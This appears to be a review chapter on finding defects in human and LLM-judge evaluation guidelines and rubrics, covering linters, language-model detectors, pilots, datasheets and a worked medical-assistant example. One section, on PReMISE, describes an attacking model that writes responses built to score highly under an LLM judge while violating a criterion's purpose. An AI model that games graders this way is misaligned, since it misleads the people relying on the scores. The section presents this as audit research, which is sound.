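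Fixing one fault can also create another, as a ruling on one kind of dog picture may have done for another kind. When Rothgeb and colleagues first presented their study in 2001, they said that almost no research had examined whether revisions fix problems without introducing new ones. They were then setting up an experiment to test the 15 worst questions and their revised versions on separate groups of respondents.

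### Errors outside the instructions

Researchers can make mistakes in running a study even if its guideline is perfect. A script might load the wrong system's summaries. A researcher might exclude awkward annotators after seeing the results, or copy a number wrongly into a table. Annotators could follow their instructions faithfully in all three cases, and checking those instructions would not reveal the errors.

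*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers on evaluating language technology and sorts their concerns into 22 kinds. Most of these have little to do with what annotators read. They include test data that a model has already seen in training, samples too small to show a difference, and unsuitable statistical tests. The review cites Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024) on flawed execution of human evaluations. The remedies it takes from that work are piloting and preregistration, which means recording the plan before collecting data.

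ReproHum, a project in which many laboratories repeat published human evaluations, suggests how much results can vary when the instructions barely change. Loakman and Lin repeated a study of fact-checking explanations for the project, keeping the original wording of the instructions and removing only the parts about criteria they were not testing. The three sources of explanations ranked in the same order as before, which would happen by chance one time in six. The average ranks of individual explanations had a correlation of only 0.52 between the two studies, so the instructions did not lead different people to the same judgement of each text. One of the three new annotators ranked a model's explanations above the human-written ones, which none of the original annotators had done.

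The original data also had a problem that no one could have found by reading the guideline. Some annotators had judged about 80 claims and others only 39, and some ranks were missing. To make a fair comparison, Loakman and Lin had to reanalyse the 40 claims used in their own study. They also gave their annotators drop-down menus that accepted only the ranks 1, 2 and 3, because even an annotator who understood the task could have typed an invalid rank.

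## Finding defects automatically

Reviewers who check guidelines by hand need training and often disagree. Software is cheaper and can check every draft the same way. Programmers use tools called linters to scan code for likely bugs before it runs. *TaskLint* (Manam, Thomas and Quinn, 2022) applied this idea to crowdsourcing instructions.

### A linter for instructions

TaskLint is based on a list of 25 types of ambiguity. Twelve concern a task's inputs, such as "Columbus", which could be a city in Ohio, Indiana or Georgia. Six concern the process, such as when workers must decide what counts as selling "a lot" of records. The other seven concern the output, for example when a form asks for a building's height without specifying the units.

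The software can detect 19 of the 25 types. It combines 12 existing language tools, including a database of acronyms, a list of vague words and a model that looks for contradictions. Each warning appears as a question or suggestion that the author can act on or dismiss.

Detecting the remaining six types would require knowledge of the world or of the author's intentions. In one example, workers have to shorten a wordy paragraph but don't know whether they may reword it or only cut words. Evaluation guidelines often have gaps like this, where every word is clear but a rule is missing.

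To test the software, Manam and colleagues recruited 20 people who had never designed crowdsourcing tasks. Each wrote instructions for three web searches, about mobile phones, Turing Award winners and professors. To avoid influencing the wording, the researchers showed them the answers that workers should find and left them to work out the instructions. The novices then revised their drafts using TaskLint's warnings. A total of 439 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk did the 60 tasks, and each worker saw only original or only revised instructions.

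The revised instructions had 1.58 times the odds of producing a correct answer. If half the answers had been correct before, this would raise the share to 61%. Workers were also about 6% faster. However, no comparison group revised its drafts without the warnings, so some of the improvement may have come from rereading the drafts. The significance test treated every answer as independent, but the answers came from 60 tasks by 20 authors, so the evidence is weaker than it appears.

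The novices judged 154 of the 330 warnings useful, including 12 of the 15 about missing units, but only one of the 14 about contradictions and three of the 18 about the process. The result for process warnings suggests that TaskLint may be less useful for evaluation guidelines, which consist mostly of directions for making a judgement. TaskLint also has no check for leading questions or undefined scale points.

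### Asking a language model to find the defects

Ruan and colleagues tested whether language models could find the defects that their students had labelled in the 466 guidelines. They wrote four prompts. One listed only the names of the categories, and another added the definitions. The other two were the same except that they also told the model to reason step by step before answering. The researchers tried each prompt with and without seven worked examples, several of which came from the students' own guideline.

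The table gives the macro-F1 for two OpenAI models of the time, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-Turbo.

| Prompt | Davinci, no examples | Davinci, examples | GPT-3.5, no examples | GPT-3.5, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Names and definitions | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Names, with reasoning | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Names and definitions, with reasoning | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

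Both models did best with definitions, reasoning and examples together. Reasoning without examples helped GPT-3.5 but made davinci worse. The 0.58 is slightly inflated because it is the best of 16 combinations, all tested on the same guidelines.

Davinci's best combination also had an accuracy of 0.83. For comparison, Ruan and colleagues trained three small classifiers on part of the collection and tested them on the rest. The most accurate, ALBERT, reached 0.80. The researchers recommended davinci with the full prompt, which cost about two cents per guideline. OpenAI has since withdrawn that model.

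### Why accuracy is misleading here

Each type of defect is absent from most guidelines, so a program can be accurate without finding any defects. For example, a program that never used the label "Others" would be right about that label 97% of the time, but it would miss all 14 guidelines that the students labeled "Others".

The next table compares davinci's best combination with an imaginary program that never flags a defect. The program's scores follow from the number of guidelines with each defect. For each category, macro-F1 averages one score for guidelines with the defect and one for guidelines without it, so this program scores below 0.5.

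| Category | Guidelines with it | Accuracy, davinci | Accuracy, never flagging | Macro-F1, davinci | Macro-F1, never flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous definition | 151 | 67% | 68% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Unclear rating | 144 | 58% | 69% | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Prior knowledge | 55 | 86% | 88% | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Edge cases | 54 | 81% | 88% | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Ethical issues | 20 | 93% | 96% | 0.53 | 0.49 |
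| Unconscious bias | 17 | 89% | 96% | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Others | 14 | 96% | 97% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Inflexible instructions | 12 | 97% | 97% | 0.65 | 0.49 |

Davinci is no more accurate in any category than the imaginary program that never flags anything. Averaged over all eight categories, that program's accuracy is about 87%, while davinci's is 83% and ALBERT's is 80%. Davinci's higher accuracy than ALBERT's is therefore almost no evidence that it is better at finding defects.

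Macro-F1 shows that davinci did find some defects. It was clearly better than the imaginary program on ambiguous definitions, unclear ratings and edge cases. Its score for inflexible instructions also looks good but is based on only 12 guidelines. It was barely better on prior knowledge, which depends on who the annotators are, and no better on "Others", for which it had no worked example.

The models also did better on guidelines written by GPT-3.5 than on real ones, which researchers most need to check. With the full prompt and examples, davinci's macro-F1 was 0.62 on the model-written guidelines and 0.54 on the real ones, while GPT-3.5's was 0.67 and 0.46. Never flagging anything would score about 0.45 on the real guidelines, so GPT-3.5 was barely better than that. In one false alarm, it said the *BiSECT* guideline didn't explain how to score texts containing random words, although the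 guideline does.

A researcher may care more about whether a guideline has any defect than about the defect's category. Ruan and colleagues report that davinci was 79% accurate on this question and suggest using its answer as a sign of a guideline's reliability. But they also report an error rate of 10% for the same question, and the two figures should add up to 100%.

The experiment excluded GPT-4 because of its cost. Current models are far more capable, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but the problem with accuracy applies to any detector of rare defects.

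### Having a model write the guideline

Ruan and colleagues also recommend having a language model write the first draft, because GPT-3.5's guidelines were defective less often than the published ones. Depending on which of the five prompts was used, about 48% to 69% of GPT-3.5's guidelines were defective. Ruan and colleagues report rates of only 9.6% to 13.8% because they divided the number of defective guidelines from each prompt by all 239 in the set, instead of by the roughly 48 that the prompt had produced.

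| Prompt | Published rate | Defective guidelines | Share of about 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 13.8% | 33 | 69% |
| Plain request, with criteria and scale | 10.5% | 25 | 52% |
| Labelled fields | 10.9% | 26 | 54% |
| Labelled fields, with criteria and scale | 9.6% | 23 | 48% |
| The same, with a list of defects to avoid | 12.6% | 30 | 63% |

Even the best prompt produced a defective guideline about half the time. Giving the model the criteria and a five-point scale seems to have helped, probably because it then had fewer details to invent. Listing the defects to avoid did not help, but the list contained only short names such as "lack of adaptability", without definitions or examples, and a human author might not have understood them well either.

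Some of these differences may be due to chance, with so few guidelines per prompt. Even the largest, between 23 and 33, would be weak evidence if it were the only comparison, and it is the largest among ten possible pairs.

### Planting faults in rubrics

A detector's score depends on the labels used to check it, and the students' labels were sometimes debatable. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, avoided this problem by adding defects to rubrics on purpose, so they knew what was wrong with each one. They started with 60 human-written rubrics, half for professional work and half for command-line tasks. They made eight copies of each rubric and introduced a different failure from the RIFT list into each copy, leaving out bad weighting. Each failure affected about half of the criteria. For example, they deleted half of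 the criteria to make a rubric incomplete. To make the language subjective, they had a model replace measurable requirements with words such as "clear".

Claude Opus 4.8, a leading model at the time, then read the 480 damaged copies and the 60 originals. For each, it had to name one of the eight failures or answer "none", and it was right in 56.7% of cases. It identified every rubric that graded the wrong objective, but it used that label about three times as often as it should have. It never identified the rubrics that required annotators to check facts without giving them a reference or procedure.

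The model judged only 18% of the original rubrics to be sound. Some of the defects it reported may have been real, since the originals were ordinary human-written rubrics, and Qi and colleagues had found several kinds of failure in a typical rubric from other collections. Even so, a detector that flags about four in five rubrics presumed sound has the same weakness as the survey appraisal form, which flagged nearly every question.

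Aich and colleagues also trained a simple statistical classifier on 17 measurements of each rubric, including the number of criteria, how much they overlapped and how many of five simulated experts considered each one essential. The classifier identified the planted failure correctly in 75.0% of cases, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Most of its errors were between similar failures, such as misaligned and rigid criteria.

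The gap between 56.7% and 75.0% exaggerates the classifier's advantage, partly because the classifier never had to recognise a sound rubric. On the damaged copies alone, the language model was right about 61% of the time, even though it still had the extra option of answering "none". The classifier also used the change in each measurement between the original and the damaged copy, whereas the language model did not have the original. Deleting criteria makes a copy shorter than its original and duplicating them makes it longer, so comparing the number of criteria is enough to identify those failures.

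An author checking a new guideline has no undamaged version to compare it with either. Aich and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing the measurements with norms from many rubrics, but they have not yet tested this. Their method may be more useful for checking revisions, because the author can compare the new version with the old one. But some of the measurements can mislead. Merging several criteria into one made rubrics harder to score fairly, yet it raised their measured relevance because each merged criterion covered more of the task.

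### Testing a rubric through its judge

Besides looking for faults in a rubric's wording, a researcher can check the scores an LLM judge gives when using the rubric. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. It gives the example of a rubric that rewards answers for being helpful, factual and clear. A judge using this rubric may give a high score to a fluent answer that promises customers 60 days to return a product, although the shop's policy allows only 30.

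Their audit has four parts:

- Three models check the form of each criterion, including whether it measures a single behaviour and has a clear scope. There are five such checks.
- Different judges apply the rubric, one judge applies it repeatedly, and the researchers also try paraphrased versions. If the rubric is reliable, the results should change little.
- A judge uses the rubric to predict which of two responses people preferred.
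- An attacking model writes responses that are meant to score highly while defeating the purpose of a criterion. An attack succeeds if the judge gives the response at least 7 out of 10 and another model, which does not know the score, confirms that it violates the criterion's purpose.

Roy and colleagues audited rubrics from six methods, including their own, and none did best on every measure. Agreement between judges was a poor guide to how easily they could be fooled. Rubrics from Inverse CAI had high agreement, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56, but 52% of attacks succeeded. Rubrics from Auto-Rubric had an alpha of only 0.32, and 30% of attacks succeeded.

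Good form did not guarantee good predictions either. Rubrics from AutoRule passed an average of only 2.1 of the five checks, but judges using them predicted human preferences 68.2% of the time. The best-formed rubrics, a revised version of the researchers' own, passed an average of 4.5 checks, and judges using them predicted preferences 64.8% of the time. The methods differ in many other ways, so this does not show that good form is harmful, only that a rubric can pass more checks on its wording than another and still predict preferences less accurately.

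The researchers then tried two repairs on their own rubrics. In the first, they selected criteria on which the preferred response usually scored higher. Accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 65.0% to 68.6%, but agreement between judges fell slightly and the rubrics passed fewer of the form checks. In the second, they had a model rewrite criteria to close loopholes, for example by adding what not to reward. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement changed little and accuracy at predicting preferences stayed at about 65%.

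The attack figures are rough. When the confirming model flagged a violation, a majority of three human annotators agreed only 72.7% of the time. If that rate held throughout, the 46.4% would fall to about 34%, before counting any violations the model missed. The audit also needs a set of human preferences, which is often what a new guideline is meant to collect. A guideline's writer could still adapt the attack by having a model write a bad summary that the guideline's wording would reward, then checking whether people score it highly.

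### Revising guidelines for language models

New annotators commonly label a few texts, compare their answers with the correct ones and clarify the instructions where they went wrong. Researchers who use language models as annotators have tried to automate this routine. In *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025) point out that people remember what they learn in such training, while a model needs it in writing. They see the need for training as a sign that the guideline is incomplete.

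In one experiment, GPT-4o marked disease names in medical abstracts and sorted them into four categories, using a guideline written for human experts. It was scored with F1, which balances missed names against false alarms. An answer counted only if both the exact words and the category were right.

| Instructions | F1 |
|---|---|
| Brief task description | 0.36 |
| Original guideline | 0.46 |
| Guideline revised by the model | 0.50 |
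| Guideline revised by a human expert, using the model's error report | 0.58 |

The human expert's revision improved on the original guideline three times as much as the model's did, but it did not help every category. For disease names that modify another noun, F1 rose from 0.22 with the original guideline to 0.51. For phrases that combine several diseases, it fell from 0.42 to 0.07. This drop was not apparent from the overall score because such phrases were rare.

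Some of the model's errors came from conventions it could hardly have inferred. For example, the human experts had marked "tumour" as a disease because a medical dictionary listed it as one, although it can also mean a physical lump. A general check for ambiguity might miss this because the word is familiar.

*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026) extended the work to three collections of medical abstracts and newer models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Each model first labelled ten abstracts, and a program found the most common kind of disagreement with the correct labels. The model then explained the pattern, turned it into a rule with exceptions and added the rule to the guideline. The process repeated until the results stopped improving.

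On 100 other abstracts, providing a guideline raised F1 much more than revising it did. On the disease collection from the earlier study, GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.46 with a brief prompt, 0.73 with the original guideline and 0.76 after three revisions. Across the collections and models, revision typically added 0.01 to 0.03. Only Gemini improved by a statistically significant amount on all three collections.

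The revisions also had side effects. In one run, GPT-5 had missed seven general disease terms in the ten abstracts, and a new rule reduced this to one. The rule also corrected some errors of a different kind, but it led the model to mark phrases it should have left alone. The researchers note that there is no standard way to check whether a revised guideline has become worse in some other respect.

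These methods compare a model's answers with correct ones, so they can reveal gaps that no checklist covers. But someone has to supply the correct answers. This is easier for disease names than for the coherence of a summary, where researchers would first have to agree on scores for a few texts. Neither study tested whether the revised guidelines helped human annotators. They may not need a rule that fixes a model's mistake, but they would still have to read it.

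## Auditing a protocol before data collection

Software can flag possible defects in a guideline, but it misses many and raises false alarms. Researchers still have to decide which defects matter in their study. The steps below are a proposed way to decide this before collecting data. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and some steps have more support than others.

| Step | What to do | Support |
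|---|---|---|
| 1. Conclude | Write down the sentence that the study should allow its authors to publish | Argument only |
| 2. Read | Have two people, working alone, check the guideline against all eight categories | Indirect: reviewers of survey questions often flag different ones |
| 3. Grade | Decide whether each defect would cause scatter, shift, exclusion or harm | Argument only |
| 4. Repair | Start with harm and shift | Experiments on ambiguous definitions, little on other categories |
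| 5. Recheck | Read the whole repaired text again | Indirect: some repairs seem to cause new errors |
| 6. Pilot | Have a few people do the task and comment on it | One small field experiment |
| 7. Freeze | Stop changing the text, then publish exactly what annotators saw | Common advice, no direct test |

### Finding and grading the defects

An audit starts with the conclusion the study is meant to support, because that conclusion determines what counts as a defect. For example, the question "Which summary do you prefer?" suits a study of readers' tastes but is a defect in a study of factual errors.

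At least one of the two readers should come from outside the research team, since authors already know what they meant. If each reader notices 60% of the defects and they miss defects independently, together they will notice 84%. Two colleagues with the same training will notice fewer, because they will probably overlook the same unexplained terms.

One question for each category gives the readers something definite to try.

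| Category | Test question |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous definition | Can you describe a text that two careful annotators would judge differently because they understood the task differently? |
| Unclear rating | If an annotator gives a 3, can you tell from the guideline why it was not a 2 or a 4? |
| Edge cases | What should an annotator do if two texts are equally good, or if one is blank? |
| Prior knowledge | What would the least experienced annotator have to look up? |
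| Unconscious bias | If you swapped the systems, would every sentence still sound natural? |
| Inflexible instructions | Does any rule force annotators to give a score they believe is wrong? |
| Ethical issues | Would the people who wrote the texts, or those who will read them, object if they knew the whole plan? |
| Others | Could a system earn top marks under these instructions and still fail at its real job? |

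The last question asks about guidelines that measure the wrong thing, which the seven named categories mostly do not cover. For each defect, readers should quote the faulty wording and describe what an annotator might do as a result. A category label alone is less useful because one defect can fit two categories.

The grades separate serious defects from trivial ones, which a simple count of defects does not do. Scatter is random error, and shift is systematic error, which matters most when it affects one system more than another. Exclusion means that suitable annotators are kept from starting or finishing the task. Harm covers effects on people, whether or not the scores change.

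*ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) separates random from systematic inconsistency and lists badly defined guidelines as a cause of the systematic kind, but a vague instruction can cause either. When readers cannot predict which will occur, they should assume the inconsistency will be systematic until a pilot shows otherwise.

### Ten principles and their conflicts

Ruan and colleagues offer ten principles for writing a guideline. Seven of them mirror the named categories:

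- define the task
- keep the wording neutral
- explain what annotators may not know
- cover unusual cases
- define the criteria and every point on the scale
- keep the instructions simple and flexible
- address ethical issues

The other three principles are to include good and bad examples, design a good interface, and end with reminders about care, requirements, feedback and quality checks. Ruan and colleagues drew the principles from the guidelines they had analysed and did not test whether following them improves judgements.

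The principles sometimes conflict. Every rule for an unusual case makes a guideline longer and more complicated. Examples clarify a task but can also anchor judgements. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each annotator a different random selection of examples. This is usually worthwhile, although it would replace some shift with scatter because annotators might then apply slightly different standards.

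Ruan and colleagues also want the instructions to define each point on the scale and leave the annotator "room for reasonable judgment". A study of people's tastes should leave much more room than one that applies a single standard.

### A draft with seven kinds of defect

Suppose a company has built a program that answers patients' messages about their medicines, and wants to compare it with the previous version. A member of the team writes this guideline:

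> Rate from 1 to 5 how much better our new assistant's replies are than the old one's. Consider accuracy, tone and HIPAA compliance. The patient messages are real.

HIPAA is a US law that, among other things, protects the privacy of health information. The 28-word draft contains all seven named defects.

| Words in the draft | Problem | Category | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "how much better" | Assumes that the new assistant is better | Unconscious bias | Shift |
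| "our new assistant's" | Reveals which replies the researchers hope will win | Unconscious bias | Shift |
| "from 1 to 5" | Leaves every number undefined | Unclear rating | Scatter |
| "from 1 to 5" | Has no clear score for a tie, or for a better reply from the old assistant | Edge cases; unconscious bias | Shift |
| "accuracy, tone and HIPAA compliance" | Combines three qualities in one score without saying how | Inflexible instructions; unclear rating | Scatter, or shift if the assistants have different strengths |
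| "accuracy" | Could mean agreement with the patient's records or with medical knowledge, and takes expertise to judge | Ambiguous definition; prior knowledge | Scatter or shift |
| "HIPAA compliance" | Assumes that annotators know the law | Prior knowledge | Scatter |
| "The patient messages are real" | Leaves out consent, identifying details and distressing content | Ethical issues | Harm, and exclusion if annotators leave |

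The scale distorts the comparison most. An annotator who finds two replies equally good might give a 1, meaning "no better", or a 3, because it is the midpoint. Suppose every annotator gives a 1 whenever the new assistant's reply is no better than the old one's. In 100 pairs, the new assistant is better in 30 and gets a 3 each time, the old one is better in 30, and 40 are ties. The average is 1.6, which looks like a small advantage for the new assistant although the two are level. The average would also be 1.6 if the old assistant had been better in all 70 of the other pairs.

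Before repairing the draft, the team has to decide what it wants to conclude. Suppose it chooses this: "Pharmacists find the new assistant's replies more accurate than the old one's, and no less sympathetic." The guideline could then read:

> This task is for qualified pharmacists. You will read messages from patients about their medicines. Two replies, A and B, appear below each message in random order. They come from two computer programs.
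>
> **1. Accuracy.** Which reply gives more accurate information about the medicine? Check both against the official leaflet beside the message. A mistake that could harm the patient counts for more than any number of harmless ones. If only one reply answers the patient's question, choose it unless it contains a mistake that could harm the patient. Choose "A", "B", "No difference" or "Cannot tell".
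>
> **2. Tone.** Which reply is more sympathetic? Ignore medical mistakes here. Choose "A", "B" or "No difference".
>
> The patients agreed to this use of their messages, and we removed details that could identify them. Some messages describe serious illness. You can stop at any time, and we will pay you for every pair you finish. Only the research team will see your answers. Please email us with any questions.

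The repaired version is about six times as long as the draft, and the added text needs checking too. A first attempt at the second question might well ask which reply is "more polite and sympathetic", which again combines two qualities, since a reply can be polite but cold. The rule about unanswered questions prevents a program that always replies "Ask your doctor" from winning on accuracy because it makes no mistakes. Pharmacists still have no rule for a pair in which both replies could harm the patient. A pilot can show whether such pairs are common enough to need one.

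With the new questions, annotators no longer record how much better the preferred reply is, so the team can report how often each assistant wins but not by how much.

### What rewording cannot fix

The team has to make sure that several statements in the repaired guideline are true. If the guideline tells pharmacists that the replies are in random order, the team must shuffle them. If the new assistant ends every message with "Take care!", employees of the company may recognise its replies, so the team should recruit pharmacists from outside the company.

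Removing identifying details is a legal and technical job. The US health department's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* describes two methods that satisfy HIPAA's Privacy Rule. The law firm Foley & Lardner summarises both in *Office of Civil Rights Releases Guidance on De-Identification of PHI*. In Expert Determination, a qualified expert uses statistical or scientific principles to establish that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. In Safe Harbor, the organisation removes 18 kinds of identifier and must not know of any way to identify someone from what remains.

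Data that pass either test fall outside the Privacy Rule, but that does not mean the patients agreed to anything. If nobody asked them, the sentence about their agreement is false and the team must delete it. De-identification can also interfere with the evaluation. The 18 identifiers include most exact dates, and without those dates a pharmacist may be unable to check advice about when to stop a drug before an operation.

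The repaired version omits HIPAA compliance because annotators cannot judge it from a reply. Compliance depends on matters such as who receives the information and how the company stores it. Defining the term would make the guideline easier to read, but annotators still could not answer the question. Someone with legal expertise should review the company's practices separately.

The team also cannot make up for missing expertise by rewriting the instructions. Pharmacists can judge accuracy, but their view of tone may differ from patients'. If the company wants to claim that patients find the new assistant more sympathetic, it needs ratings from patients.

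### Trying the task on people

Looking at a task from the annotator's side may not be enough to find its faults. *WingIt* (Manam and Quinn, 2018) describes an earlier tool, Fantasktic, that helped beginners write crowdsourcing tasks. Its guided form for writing instructions improved workers' answers, but its preview of the worker's view of the task made no difference.

A pilot can begin by asking two or three people to explain the task in their own words. For example, pharmacists comparing replies to a patient's question could describe what makes one reply more accurate than another, and what they would do if neither answered the question. A pharmacist who describes writing style when asked about accuracy has misunderstood the criterion. The closest evidence for this step comes from cognitive interviews in survey research, which helped predict when respondents would ask for clarification.

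For a larger group, researchers can add check questions to the real items. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), each crowdworker labelled 20 quotes with two check questions mixed in. To build the checks, the researchers ranked pairs of quotes and labels by how well earlier workers had agreed on them. If those workers shared a misreading, new workers who repeated it would pass, so the team that wrote the guideline should confirm each answer. The researchers also asked workers how well they had understood the task. Such self-reports are easier to collect but less informative, because people who have misread an instruction may feel sure they understood it.

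The best evidence for running a pilot comes from *Prototype Tasks* (Gaikwad, Chhibber and colleagues, 2017). A prototype task is a paid trial in which three to seven workers do a few items and comment on the design. The requester reads their comments and answers, then revises the task before launching it.

In the field experiment, seven experienced requesters each designed three tasks with known pitfalls. Workers had to classify websites' positions on legalising marijuana, copy answers to search queries from web pages, and summarise a video. After a trial on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the requesters revised their designs. The researchers then randomly assigned workers to the original or revised version. Requesters compared pairs of results without knowing which version had produced them, and preferred those from the revised task 51 times and those from the original 31 times.

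That is 62% of the choices, a worthwhile but not enormous improvement. As with TaskLint, some of the benefit may have come from taking a second look. The significance test treated the 82 choices as independent, although they came from only seven people. Reaching significance with so few participants therefore doesn't point to a large effect, although Gaikwad and colleagues suggest it does.

The content of the workers' comments is at least as useful. Nearly half of the feedback (49%) concerned the interface and accessibility, and the rest covered unclear instructions, missing examples and bad grammar. An audit of the wording alone would have missed many of the interface problems. In the medical study, a pilot might show that the leaflet opens in a new window and hides the replies.

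A small pilot is more likely to reveal common problems than rare ones. If one annotator in five would misread an instruction, the chance that at least one of seven does so is 1 - 0.8⁷, or 79%. With three annotators it is 49%. If only one in 20 would misread it, the chance with seven annotators is 30%. An edge case that occurs in 2% of texts has only an 18% chance of appearing among ten chosen at random, so researchers should deliberately include difficult texts in the pilot.

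### Comparing two wordings

If the readers disagree about whether a phrase is a problem, researchers can randomly assign annotators to two versions of it. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) used this method on a larger scale, with 307 people who each classified 100 images. The study randomly varied whether they received clear rules, incomplete rules or general standards, and whether they had a financial incentive. It reports that clear rules and higher pay both improved performance.

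Most pilots are too small for such a comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two wordings at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly this many independent answers for each wording:

n = 16 × s² / d²

The spread of individual answers, s, is about 0.5 for a choice between A and B. If one wording raises the share of people who choose A from 50% to 60%, researchers need about 400 answers per wording to detect the difference. If it raises the share to 80%, about 40 are enough. Several answers from one annotator provide less information than the same number from different annotators.

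A pilot with ten people per wording can reveal a phrase that fails badly, but it cannot show that two phrases are equivalent. If both seem defensible, researchers can use both in the main study and report how much the results differ. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* recommends this for language models, because repeating one design does not show what another would produce. The median kappa was 0.91 between repeated runs of the same design and 0.76 between different designs. The two figures come from slightly different versions of kappa, so the size of the drop is approximate. Filtering out the models' low-confidence labels did not solve the problem.

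### Repairing instructions during the work

Manam and Quinn's WingIt system leaves most of the repair of instructions until workers have started. A worker who finds an unclear instruction can edit it, or ask a question and suggest an answer. In one version, the worker waits up to three minutes for the requester to approve or correct the suggestion. In the other, the worker carries on, and the suggestion becomes part of the instructions for everyone else unless the requester later rejects it.

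Manam and Quinn tested the system with 304 workers on 34 web-search tasks, in which they had planted 65 ambiguities. They acted as the requesters themselves.

| How workers dealt with unclear instructions | Correct answers | Planted ambiguities resolved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Edited them and waited for approval | 64% | 24 |
| Asked a question and waited for approval | 63% | 25 |
| Asked a question and carried on | 41% | 13 |
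| Edited them and carried on | 40% | 10 |
| Had no way to ask or edit | 39% | Not applicable |

Workers' suggestions helped only when someone who knew the right answer checked them promptly. Otherwise, wrong guesses misled later workers and cancelled out the benefit of the right ones. Manam and Quinn believe accuracy could eventually reach 100% once workers clear up every ambiguity. That seems optimistic, because workers resolved fewer than half even with immediate replies.

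WingIt has one advantage over a pilot. Manam and Quinn point out that a trial on a few items can reveal only the problems in those items, while workers who can ask questions throughout the task may find the rest.

If researchers add a rule about harmful mistakes partway through an evaluation, judgements from before and after the change are hard to compare. If most of one assistant's replies were judged before the change, it would also favour or penalise that assistant. Researchers can get much of the benefit of revising the instructions by letting pilot annotators ask questions and suggest answers, then finalising the instructions before the main study begins.

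### Freezing the text

After the pilot, researchers should save the guideline with a version number and make no further changes. They should exclude pilot judgements from the results if the instructions have changed since. If a serious defect appears during the main study, the safest course is to stop, correct the guideline and collect the affected judgements again. If the defect only adds random variation to the judgements, researchers may reasonably finish with the original text and report the problem.

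Other people may change the instructions without telling the researchers who wrote them. In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), an interview study about labelling data for systems that interpret their surroundings, one expert said that annotation firms receive guidelines from clients but "frequently revise them to improve efficiency". Researchers who hire such a firm should ask for the final version and screenshots, then publish both with any training material. Publishing their own version instead could mislead anyone who tries to repeat the study.

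### Why a complete record is not enough

The Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS) is a standard form for recording how a human evaluation was done. In *The Human Evaluation Datasheet*, Shimorina and Belz (2022) describe a version with 29 questions about the experiment and 17 more for each criterion, so a study with two criteria would need 63 answers. Early users found most of the form straightforward but a lot of work. Shimorina and Belz acknowledge that researchers have little incentive to complete it, because it mainly helps later researchers.

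*HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025), the latest version of the Human Evaluation Datasheet, has five sections: the paper and its resources, the systems, the sample and annotators, the criteria, and ethics. It splits several broad questions into specific ones, such as whether annotators are experts, are paid, or already know the researchers. For each criterion, researchers copy in the exact definition and question that annotators see.

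Belz and Thomson recommend completing the form once the design is final but before the experiment starts, as part of preregistration. The design should not change after that, although researchers can update facts such as the number of annotators. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) likewise notes that researchers can fill in most of the datasheet in advance.

HEDS also has a sensible rule for working out what a study measured. Researchers match each criterion to a standard list by looking first at the question annotators answered, then at the interface, the definition and the training, and last at the criterion's name. Under this rule, the medical draft measures which reply is "better" overall, even if the paper calls the result "accuracy".

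Still, the form is meant to record a design, not assess it. The company could complete it for the original medical draft. It would enter "no definition given" for the definition of accuracy, which the form explicitly allows, list the scale's five values, from 1 to 5, and copy in the leading question word for word. If no committee reviewed the study, the company can enter "No ethical approval obtained". The online tool warns users about blank fields and invalid combinations of answers, but the completed form could contain neither. It would help a reader spot the defects, but by then the company may have collected the data.

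In *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) argue that forms such as datasheets describe data without measuring their quality. They propose an alternative, DataRubrics, for assessing papers that introduce datasets. It covers ten dimensions, including data sources, annotators, quality checks and annotation guidelines. A person or a language model labels the paper on each dimension, and must justify each label and cite the relevant part of the paper.

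Even this kind of assessment is prone to error. Winata and colleagues had experts label NeurIPS papers and other experts check the labels. They then re-examined 100 of the labels with help from GPT-4.1 mini and found that 26% were still wrong. Many of the errors came from confusing human annotation with annotation by a model.

DataRubrics records whether a paper's guidelines include instructions, scoring rubrics and examples. This is more demanding than asking only whether guidelines exist, but it does not show whether a rubric is good, and examples can introduce bias. If the company added a scoring table and two example replies to its medical draft, the record would look more complete, but the guideline would be more biased than before if both replies came from the new assistant.
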